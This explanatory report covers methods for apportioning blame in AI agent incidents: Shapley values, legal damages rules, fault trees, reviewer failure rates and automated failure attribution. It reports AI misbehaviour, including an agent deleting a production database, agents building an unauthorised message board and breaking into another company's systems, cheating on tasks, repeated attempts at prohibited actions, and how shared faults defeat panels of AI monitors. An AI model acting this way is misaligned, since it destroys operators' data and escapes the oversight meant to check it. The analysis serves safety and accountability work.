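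In their second simulation, four agents chose between two levels of a graph at each step. The team gained a point if at least m of them chose the lower level and lost one otherwise, and all four always chose the upper level. If m is 1, any agent could have fixed the problem alone. Blaming each agent for what it could have gained alone, a numerical version of the but-for test, therefore assigns four times the shortfall in total. If m is 2, this method assigns no blame, while the Banzhaf index assigns one and a half times the shortfall. The Shapley value always assigns exactly the shortfall. Average participation assigns all of it when m is 1 but only a fifteenth when m is 4, so it assigns the least blame for the failures that need the most coordination to fix.

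The three authors also considered investigators who don't fully know how the agents behave. Applying the Shapley formula to a best estimate typically over-blamed an agent, and more so as uncertainty grew. An investigator can avoid this by giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. However, this approach leaves more of the shortfall unassigned to any agent.

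All this comes from small simulations in which the researchers could calculate the best joint behaviour, which nobody can do for PocketOS and its suppliers. But their central result does not depend on the simulations, because it is a proof that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Anyone who wants shares that add up, treat equals equally and assign nothing to the uninvolved has to accept that an agent may get more blame for helping.

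### What the value function should measure

Someone still has to decide what a group's number means. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, describe an incident as a tree of choices, together with what each player knew when choosing. They then distinguish three ways in which a group can be responsible:

- Forward: the group could have guaranteed from the start that the harm would not occur.
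- Strategic: at some point in what actually happened, the group could still have guaranteed this, given what its members knew.
- Causal: a different choice by the group would have prevented the harm, with everyone else's strategy held fixed. This is the but-for test applied to groups.

In each case they look for the smallest such groups, give value 1 to any group that contains one, and calculate Shapley values.

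In their example, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a loaded gun. Guard 3 and one of the others must hold back to guarantee the prisoner's life, so the forward shares are 2/3 for guard 3 and 1/6 for each of the others. Now suppose guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3, who has watched both, shoots. Guard 3 bears all the strategic responsibility. He also bears all the causal responsibility if he would have fired whatever the others did, but if he fired only to finish what guard 1 had started, he and guard 1 get 1/2 each. Guard 1's share can therefore be 1/6, zero or 1/2, depending on the question. (In the small model all three notions agree, because either the agent alone or both token owners together could have ruled out the harm.)

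Baier and colleagues also disagree with Halpern about Suzy and Billy, and hold the two equally responsible for breaking the bottle. Halpern's verdict depends on holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, which no player chose. Baier and colleagues argue that if two assassins, each unaware of the other, shot the same person, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. This is a good argument about culpability but a weaker one about causal contribution. If the log shows that the agent used only T1, the toolmaker still gets a Shapley value of 1/6 for a token the agent never used, unless the investigator changes the value function.

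### Dividing damages

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, applied the Shapley value to wrongdoers who together owe compensation to a victim. The value of a group of wrongdoers is the damage they would have caused without the others. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, work this out for injuries that follow one another. The first wrongdoer causes damage d₁, the second makes it worse by d₂ and the third by d₃, and no later injury could have happened without all the earlier ones. The three wrongdoers were all necessary for d₃, so they split it three ways. The first two split d₂, and the first pays d₁ alone:

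- First wrongdoer: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3
- Second wrongdoer: d₂/2 + d₃/3
- Third wrongdoer: d₃/3

Ferey and Dehez show that these shares meet a fairness test that courts already recognise. The test requires every group to pay at least the damage it would have caused alone, and at most the damage that would not have happened without it.

A lawyer may still object to the symmetry axiom, because an operator who knew exactly what its token could do gets the same 1/6 as one who had no warning. Ferey and Dehez reply by giving each party a weight for its degree of fault and dividing each part of the damage in proportion to the weights. They find this method in a 2001 English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on the forecourt of the bank, her employer, and a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court put the damage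 from the fall at £53,945 and from the amputation at £112,008, and held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the trust 75%. The bank's share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have borne £109,949.

Weights work well when each injury adds to the last, but they can give bad results when causes are redundant. If the operator has a weight of 3 for carelessness and the agent and toolmaker have weights of 1 each, dividing the three brackets of the small model by weight gives the operator (T1) a share of 3/4 − 3/5 = 0.15 and the toolmaker (T2) a share of 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.3. The careless operator's share is now smaller than it was with equal weights, and half that of the careful toolmaker. A safer procedure is to calculate equal-weight shares first and then divide the tokens' joint third by fault, which gives the operator 1/4 and the toolmaker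 1/12.

The fairness test also has trouble with redundant causes. Removing either token alone would not have prevented the harm, so neither token's owner may pay anything, and the agent bears it all. Ferey and Dehez mention two fires that together destroy a house, though either would have destroyed it alone. No division of the damage passes the test in that case, but the Shapley value still assigns half to each fire.

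### Who counts as a player

Suppose there had been only one token, T, so that A and T were both necessary. Each would get a share of 1/2. If an investigator instead listed T as two necessary factors, such as "the token was in the file" and "the token allowed deletions", each of the three factors would get 1/3. The token's total share would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 without any change in the facts.

Splitting can also reduce a share. If the operator had left two tokens in the file, either of which would have worked, this would be the familiar model with T1 and T2, and the operator's side would have 1/3. By this measure, leaving a second working token in the file makes the operator less responsible. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) found the same two-way effect in voting, where a player can gain or lose power by dividing its votes between two identities.

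*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), which deals with paying people for data, gives a formula for the case where every player is necessary. If one of n players splits into k necessary parts, its total share grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). For n = 2 and k = 2, the factor is 4/3, so a share of 1/2 becomes 2/3. The paper also proves that no rule can both give exact Shapley shares to the reported players and stop people from gaining by splitting. In a dispute over blame, each side instead wants the description that makes its own share smaller.

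Grouping everything that belongs to one party before calculating solves the problem of the operator's two tokens, since the operator then counts once and gets 1/2 however many it left. But it does not settle which party the agent belongs to, and the agent cannot pay its 2/3 share itself. If the operator answers for the agent, A and T1 become one player that could have caused the harm alone, so the operator's share is 1 and the toolmaker's is 0. If the toolmaker answers for the agent, the shares are reversed. Adding the agent's 2/3 to the operator's 1/6 after the calculation would instead have given the operator 5/6 and the toolmaker 1/6. The calculation therefore cannot replace a decision about who answers for the agent, and here that decision determines almost the whole result.

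### Scoring the parts of an agent system

Calculating exact Shapley values for n players means evaluating 2ⁿ groups, which quickly becomes impractical. Each additional player doubles the work, and thirty players would require more than a billion evaluations. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) calculated exact values for five parts of an agent by testing all 32 combinations. On questions that require combining several facts, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 on an accuracy score from 0 to 1. Planning had a value of −0.029, so adding it made the answers slightly worse on average.

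The usual solution is to sample orders at random and average over the sample. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* to find out which actions led to a disaster in each of three simulated worlds of language-model agents: an economy with 10 agents, a stock market with 10 and a social network with 20. The disasters were, respectively, extreme uncertainty about inflation, extreme market volatility and extreme polarisation of opinion.

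Each player in their game is one action by one agent at one step. To find the value of a group of actions, the researchers reran the simulation, keeping those actions and replacing every other action with a safe one chosen by experts. The economy runs averaged about 34 steps, or about 340 actions, which form more than 10¹⁰⁰ groups, so they estimated the scores from 1,000 samples. To check the estimates, they calculated exact scores in the economy and the market with only four agents and five steps. The estimated scores nearly matched the exact ones, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions.

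Tang and colleagues then replaced the actions with the highest scores and measured how far the risk fell. They compared this with random choice, two methods that ask a language model to judge the record, and an existing counterfactual method. With GPT-4o mini in the economy, replacing the ten highest-scoring actions cut the risk by 45%, against 27% for the counterfactual method and 14% for the better of the two language-model judges. Across five models and three worlds, with either the top three or the top ten actions replaced, the Shapley scores came first in 24 of 30 comparisons. They did worst in the social network, where they came first in six of ten.

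This is decent evidence that the scores identify actions worth changing, but the test is somewhat biased in their favour because it uses the same safe replacements that produced them. Different experts might also choose different safe actions. A Shapley value always depends on how researchers define absence, and other work defines it differently. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats a part of an agent as absent when a weaker default model does its job.

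The replayed agents also cannot react. If one trader's panic selling is replaced with a safe action, the others still make the trades they made in the original run, even if they sold only because the first one did. Letting them react would mean running the models again for each group, and Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that such reruns take a lot of computation and are unstable. They have a language model trace which statements in a single record depend on which others, and calculate shares from that instead. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than the exhaustive method, and the two rankings of the agents mostly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.814). The order of the agents' work made no difference in that system, whereas in the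 PocketOS incident the agent had to find the token before it could send the command.

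## Fault trees and the probability of combined failures

Counterfactual tests and Shapley values start from a harm that has already happened. Engineers who design reactors and rockets work out in advance which combinations of failures would be enough to cause a harm, and how likely each combination is. Their main method is fault tree analysis, which investigators also use after accidents.

Fault trees came out of American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, which discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry used it sooner. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues,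 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the probability of catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

### Building a tree

The analyst starts with one precisely described harm, the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the event, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. The analyst then repeats the question for each cause until reaching basic events, which the tree does not break down further.

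*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses a lock in Utrecht as its example. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a "fish doorbell" when fish are waiting, and the lock operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails or if nobody raises the alarm, which happens only if the public and the operator both fail to act.

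A cut set is any set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if, with any one event removed, the remaining events would not be enough. The lock has two minimal cut sets, {electricity} and {public, operator}. The first contains only one event, so the electricity supply is a single point of failure.

The tree for the small model of the PocketOS incident looks like this:

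```
Agent deletes the database (AND)
├── A: the agent decides to delete
└── A working token is within reach (OR)
    ├── T1: the operator's token
    └── T2: the toolmaker's token
```

Its minimal cut sets are {A, T1} and {A, T2}. In the modelled incident both of them occurred at once.

Before drawing anything, the analyst has to decide where the system ends and how finely to divide it. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), illustrate this with a telephone. If the bell is too quiet, the system is the telephone on the desk, but if there is static on the line, the system extends to the wires outside. In the real PocketOS case, the lack of a visible backup belongs in a tree for "the rental firms have no bookings on Saturday" but not in one for "the volume is gone". In the Saturday tree it sits under one AND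 gate with the agent's decision, the token and Railway's immediate deletion, and these four form a minimal cut set that any one repair would have broken. (A fire at the data centre would have a cut set of its own.)

Caltais and colleagues also connect cut sets to the definitions of actual cause. Under the two older Halpern–Pearl definitions, every member of a minimal cut set that occurred is a cause, so A, T1 and T2 each count. Under the modified definition, as before, A is a cause alone and the two tokens are a cause only as a pair. The researchers show that, for standard fault trees, the modified definition depends only on the tree's logic and not on how it is drawn. Removing a failure from a tree of AND and OR gates can never make another failure appear, so holding other events fixed never helps to prevent the harm. The toolmaker's lawyer therefore can't use the variable "T2 is in reach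 and T1 is not", because a standard fault tree has no gate for "not". The lawyer can still argue about which basic events belong in the tree.

### Event trees

An event tree works in the opposite direction from a fault tree, starting with one initiating event and following it forward in time, with a branch wherever a safeguard or a person might succeed or fail. Each path ends in an outcome, and multiplying the probabilities along it gives the probability of that outcome.

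Suppose the agent decides to delete in 1% of its tasks, and each token is within reach in 10% of them, independently of the other and of the agent's decision. (These numbers are invented.) Starting from the agent's decision, the event tree has three paths:

| What follows the decision | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| T1 is in reach | Deletion | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| T1 is not in reach, but T2 is | Deletion | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009 |
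| Neither is in reach | No harm | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081 |

The harmful paths add up to 0.0019, or 19 deletions in every 10,000 tasks. The fault tree gives the same answer. Each minimal cut set has probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the two add up to 0.002. This sum includes the case with both tokens twice, so we subtract 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

A fault tree traces the ways a particular harm could come about. An event tree starts from one event and follows its possible outcomes, including those that did not happen, so it can help show how close an incident came to being worse. Kaya and colleagues report that at DataTalks.Club, the deleted data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that AWS support held internally. Without that snapshot, the data would have been lost permanently. An event tree starting from the deletion would include that outcome, but a fault tree for "the service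 was down for a day" would not.

### Which event matters most

Reliability engineers rank basic events with importance measures. Birnbaum importance is the difference between the probability of harm if the event were certain and the probability if it were impossible:

- For A: 0.19 − 0 = 0.19
- For T1: 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009

Fussell–Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by the probability of the harm:

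- For A: 0.0019 / 0.0019 = 1
- For T1: 0.001 / 0.0019 ≈ 0.53

(Some analysts instead use the fraction by which the risk would fall if the event became impossible. That gives 0.47 for T1.)

Birnbaum importance shows where a small change in probability would have the largest effect. Fussell–Vesely importance measures how much of the present risk involves a given event. It is also useful for diagnosis here, because it implies that someone who knows only that the agent deleted the database should think it 53% likely that the operator's token was within reach.

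Recalculating the tree is often a clearer way to choose repairs. Halving the agent's error rate halves the risk, to 0.00095. Halving only the chance of T1 reduces the risk to 0.00145. Halving the chances for both tokens reduces it to 0.000975, which is nearly as good as improving the agent and probably easier for the people concerned.

Neither measure reflects culpability. Their only inputs are a diagram and some probabilities, so an operator who ignored a warning about the token gets the same score as one who never received any. Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on the event's own probability, so an agent that decided to delete in half of its tasks would still score 0.19. The agent's Fussell–Vesely importance would still be 1 if it made that decision once in a million tasks, because the decision belongs to every cut set. If the toolmaker became so careless that T2 was within reach half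 the time, the operator's Fussell–Vesely importance would fall from 0.53 to 0.18 with no change in the operator's conduct.

### Error rates for people and for agents

The probabilities for a valve or a pump come from records of past failures. For people, engineers use human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely someone is to get a particular task wrong in particular conditions. One current method is the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022.

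The analyst first writes out the scenario and picks out the human tasks that matter. Each task can fail in up to five ways: the person does not detect a cue, misunderstands the situation, makes a wrong decision, carries out the action wrongly, or fails to coordinate with another team. Twenty factors describe the conditions. Familiarity, the quality of the available information and the complexity of the task set the base probabilities, and the other factors, such as training, staffing and fatigue, carry weights that adjust them. The sum over the ways of failing is P_c. A separate calculation gives P_t, the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. The overall probability of error is

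1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer has to approve an agent's deletion command before it runs. The reviewer has a 2% chance of misreading the command and a 3% chance of understanding it and approving it anyway, so P_c is 5%. If there is also a 10% chance that the approval window closes before the reviewer has finished, and the command then runs by default, the total probability of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. Most of that risk comes from the time limit, which the reviewer probably did not choose. For the real estimates, the NRC collected data from plant operations, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement.

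The NRC's vocabulary applies easily to agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents' errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, which are almost exactly the first four of the NRC's categories. The arithmetic also applies, since a fault tree needs only a probability for each basic event. However, the NRC's weights do not suit agents, because they account for conditions such as a cold room, which should not make an agent err more often, but not for a badly worded prompt or a misleading error message. An agent's error rate therefore has to come from tests on the agent itself, usually by running it many times (a later section covers such reruns).

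In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this for three agents that read official web pages and listed the hazard statements for a chemical. A voting program kept each statement that a majority of the agents reported. The team ran each agent ten times on each of nine substances. On substances with several hazard statements, the agent running GPT-5-mini never failed, the one running Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and the one running the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70.

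The team then combined these rates in a model where the vote fails if any two agents fail or if the voting program fails. The system's estimated failure probability was between 3.6% and 6.2%, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best agent alone and 34% to 38% for the worst. Voting was therefore much more reliable than the worst agent, but it did not clearly beat the best one. A voting program that failed on 5% of requests would also have removed most of the system's advantage over the middle agent. The actual votes went somewhat better than the model predicted, but nine substances are too few to distinguish the voting system from the best agent with any confidence.

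A rate measured this way applies to an agent doing a particular mix of tasks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that the same model can be reliable for one user but not another, because the probability of failure depends on how often each kind of request comes up. The rebuilt incidents of Wang and colleagues are an extreme case, since agents hardly ever made the reported mistake once the blamed cause was removed. The agent's decision may similarly depend on whether it finds a token. If finding one makes the agent five times as likely to decide to delete, the small model's risk rises from 0.0019 to 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095.

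Rare errors are harder still to estimate, because a test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries while a deployed model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a test. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. A developer can use forecasts this accurate to anticipate a problem, but they are not much help in deciding whether an agent's contribution to a loss was 5% or 50%.

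Where there are no usable rates, some researchers use risk bands or scores. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, trace paths from each to possible harms, assign the risk to a band, and record their assumptions. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate a score for each failure path. The score for a simulated warehouse robot was 2,563,283, with no unit, and they advise using such scores only for comparison.

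The more basic difficulty is listing the events. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can specify most failure modes in advance, but language models in open-ended settings can fail in ways that look like success. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets aside both fault trees and event trees. It argues that event trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts and miss hazards that arise from how the parts interact. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long made a similar argument about failure-chain models in general.

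### Reviewers that miss the same things

Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the probability of both only if the failures are independent. Suppose an operator has two AI reviewers check every command, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, both reviewers miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the dangerous commands.

Engineers allow for common causes with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables every component in the group. If half of each reviewer's misses have such a cause, the shared part is 5% and each reviewer has another 5% of its own. Both then miss a dangerous command with probability

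0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0525

or 5.25%, over five times the independent figure. (A stricter version, in which the separate misses happen only when the shared cause is absent, gives 5.26%.) A third reviewer of the same kind would lower this only to about 5.01%. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, prove the general result: no number of reviewers with the same shared cause can bring the probability of a miss below the shared part.

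A beta factor of one half would be very high for machinery. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives 1% to 10% as typical for well-designed redundant equipment. But one half looks realistic for language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.46 if each judge misses 10%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, which gives a beta factor of about 0.23 by the same calculation.

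The dependence can be much stronger between two copies of one model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but the actual figure was 36.3%. Failures were less correlated between agents from different vendors, but still far from independent. More accurate models may not solve this either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors are more strongly correlated.

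Some of the overlap would remain even if the reviewers had nothing in common. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. A human reviewer doesn't share an AI reviewer's training data but may well miss the same cleverly disguised command.

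A shared input can be as bad as a shared model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) tested panels of three AI reviewers, which fail if two reviewers vote wrongly. The panels failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks in normal conditions, and on 99.6% when the researchers introduced a fault into what all three reviewers observed. The experiment does not measure how often such faults occur in practice.

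For an investigator, a common cause is a basic event in its own right, and somebody is often answerable for it. If two reviewers running on the same model both approve a deletion, it is more useful to ask who decided to check a model's work with the same model twice than to treat the approvals as two separate mistakes.

Adding a common cause can also bring a missing party into the tree. In the small model, both tokens might be too powerful because the platform makes powerful tokens the easiest kind to create, as Abdelwahab conceded Railway does. Suppose this default accounts for half of each token's 10%. The chance that at least one token is within reach then falls from 19% to 14.7%, because the two tokens now tend to be too powerful together. Dependence of this kind lowers the risk when either failure is enough, but raises it when both are necessary. The tree also gains a third minimal cut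 set, made up of the agent's decision and the platform's default. The default has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.34, nearly the same as the 0.36 for each token's remaining causes.

### An agent that keeps trying

A fault tree usually gives each basic event a fixed probability. This suits a valve that somebody opens once a day. An agent may make many attempts within one task, and if each has an independent 1% chance of getting past a restriction, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

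1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An analyst who tested single attempts and entered 0.01 for the whole task would understate the probability by a factor of 63. The 63% figure itself assumes that the attempts are alike. An agent that tries one token, reads the error message and looks for a better token is searching for a route, so blocking one route may only lead it to try another.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a better model for this. On each attempt, the agent may complete the task legitimately, stop safely, have an effect outside its permitted scope, or carry on. If the probability of an out-of-scope effect is e per attempt, and the probability that the run ends in any of the three ways is h, then the chance of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is

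(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

With e at 1% and no other way for the run to end, this gives the same 63% for 100 attempts. If the agent also has a 5% chance of giving up on each attempt, h is 6% and the result drops to about 17%. Limiting the run to ten attempts also lowers the risk, to just under 10% even if the agent never gives up.

Real rates also change with the situation. In an OpenAI security evaluation in 2026, agents built an unauthorised message board, and many of them later broke into another company's systems. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Bouke calculates from this that a never-solved task was 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. An agent given an impossible task can only stop or go out of bounds. In another test that Bouke cites, giving GPT-5 the option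 of flagging a task for a human cut its rate of cheating on contradictory tasks from 54% to 9%.

Sometimes the stopping mechanism fails. In one of the 22 incidents Bouke reviewed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model later involved at PocketOS, tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration blocked the abort. The model tried to give up seven more times, though anyone who counted only its continued actions would have thought it was being persistent.

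Bouke's model also divides e into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of bounds and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. The developer is mostly responsible for a, which depends mainly on training and instructions, while whoever runs the environment is responsible for b, which depends mainly on permissions and isolation. In one study that Bouke cites, an agent attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, an agent attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Both agents attempted prohibited actions in most runs, but the second environment stopped a much larger share of the attempts.

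Estimating the two factors separately comes closer to what an investigator of blame needs than a single failure rate does. Bouke warns, however, that it does not cleanly separate the agent's part from the environment's, because what an agent attempts depends on what it finds. Few people collect the data needed for these estimates. Of the 102 safety evaluations in the review, at most 11 recorded blocked attempts well enough to estimate both factors. Incident reports are even less useful, because people who write them after the harm describe the attempt that succeeded and seldom count those that a barrier stopped.

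## Finding the decisive error in an agent's log

After a failure, a developer seldom has error rates or a fault tree and usually has to work from a log of the run, which is slow to read. A team of agents can take more than a hundred steps before it returns a wrong result, and the decisive error may be far from the step where the problem became visible. Since 2025, researchers have tried using language models to find this error, an approach they call automated failure attribution. A model acting as judge reads the log and names one agent and one step as the source of the failure.

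Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined what the judge should look for. Take a failed trajectory τ in which one agent acts at each step, and write Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success. Replace the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, let the run continue from there, and call the result τ′. The step is a decisive error if failure has become success:

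Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise

If several steps qualify, the judge should name the earliest.

This is the but-for test applied to each step of a log, with ties going to the earliest step. When a failure has redundant causes, the run has no decisive error. For example, two agents might each put a wrong figure into a report that either figure alone would have spoiled. The rule for ties also discards information, since the PocketOS agent's decision to delete, its search for a token and its unchecked command might all qualify, but only the earliest would count.

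### Who&When and three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two public tests for AI assistants, and most need web searches, calculation or both. A program called CaptainAgent automatically assembled 126 of the systems, which supplied one run each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialist agents. Its logs are longer, with up to 130 steps. Experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain, then settled those by discussion.

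The researchers tried three methods of judging:

- **All at once.** The judge receives the task and the whole log, and names the agent and the step in one answer.
- **Step by step.** The judge receives the log one step at a time and says after each whether the decisive error has occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search.** The judge says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left. A log of 128 steps takes seven choices.

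A judge that reads the whole log at once may lose track if the log is long. A judge that reads step by step stops when it finds a mistake, before seeing whether a later agent corrects it. In a binary search, one wrong choice permanently rules out the step that contains the decisive error.

The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the decisive step, and accuracy fell as logs grew longer. Judges were better at identifying the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at identifying the step when they read the log step by step. A developer who relied on the judge with the best step accuracy would have repaired the wrong step about six times out of seven.

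### What improved the results in 2026

Several later methods give the judge more structure. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the judge mark out the stretch of the log that contains the failure before choosing a step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called CHIEF to turn the log into a graph of causes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called EMFA to trace how an error spreads. The table gives the percentages that Liao and colleagues compiled for Who&When, for judges that did not know the correct answer to the task.

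| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, automatic systems | Step, automatic systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | 68.5 | 27.8 | 63.5 | 39.7 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
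| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the automatic systems, whose logs are short, all three original methods found the right step less often than random guessing would have. The best newer method finds it half the time.

CHIEF first divides the log into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used. For each subtask, a language model writes down what success would have required. The method works back from the end of the run to find subtasks that didn't meet their requirements, and looks within them for the agents and steps at fault. Last, it checks whether each suspected agent or step made the error or only passed on a bad input, and drops errors that the system later corrected.

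The graph was not much use by itself. When the judge knew the correct answer, adding the graph raised step accuracy on the hand-built system from 5% to 19% but cut agent accuracy from 50% to 38%. Adding the search and the final check as well raised step accuracy to 29% and agent accuracy to 78%. CHIEF also divides each task with the help of human-written solutions to other questions from the same two tests, which an incident investigator would not have.

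EMFA starts at the step where the failure appears and traces back the information that led to it. A model then follows those links forward and marks where a deviation entered, which steps passed it on, and whether anyone corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that does not work. Each search contributes at most two candidates for the decisive error, and a model decides which one, if repaired, would have saved the run. Removing the search for spreading errors reduced step accuracy on the hand-built system from 32.8% to 1.7%, and removing the search for loops reduced it on the automatic systems from 50% to 33%.

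EMFA beat CHIEF by two logs out of 58 on the hand-built system, but EMFA ran on GPT-4o and CHIEF on DeepSeek-V3.2. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA on three newer models, it found 25% to 29% of the decisive steps on the hand-built system and about 40% on the automatic ones, which is no better than CHIEF. There is therefore very little evidence about which structure is best, though there is good evidence that structure helps. Most of these results come from models well behind the strongest of late 2026, but a newer model evidently does not guarantee a better score.

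One older method, which reruns each failed task many times, beats both on long logs. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that it found 41.4% of the steps on the hand-built system when given the correct answers, and that it used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as CHIEF. The next section covers reruns.

Fuller logs may improve attribution as much as better methods do. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it could see at the time. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the Who&When cases cannot be attributed reliably for this reason. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems, including a coding agent, and records every prompt, the history each agent could see, the tool results and the system's design. Their judge was an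 agent that could open any step. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3% with full records, compared with 54% and 17% with outputs alone.

This comparison is easier to interpret than the comparisons between methods, because only the records changed while the judge and the failures stayed the same. Operators can apply the result with little effort by saving agents' inputs before anything goes wrong. An agent that reports a wrong date may have misread its source or accurately repeated what another agent told it, and a log of outputs alone may not show which happened.

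### The researcher and the verifier

Suppose a team of agents is preparing a market briefing. At step 3, a researcher agent invents a sales figure. At step 4, a writer agent puts the figure into the draft. At step 5, a fact-checking agent approves the draft. At step 6, the team delivers it to a client.

The briefing would have been right if the researcher had found the true figure, or if the verifier had rejected the draft, since the team could then have gone back for the true figure. Both steps are therefore decisive errors under the 2025 definition. The researcher's step, step 3, came first, so the label goes to the researcher.

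Chen and colleagues use a different definition. They look for the step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure

The run was still recoverable after step 3 because a verifier was scheduled to check the figure. No further check was scheduled after step 5, so the verifier's error is labeled the decisive one. Chen and colleagues explain why using a nearly identical case.

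The methods in the earlier sections don't distinguish between the two agents. The harm required both the invention and the missed check, so each is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2, and together they form a single minimal cut set. The two benchmarks give different answers only because one breaks the tie by time and the other by job description.

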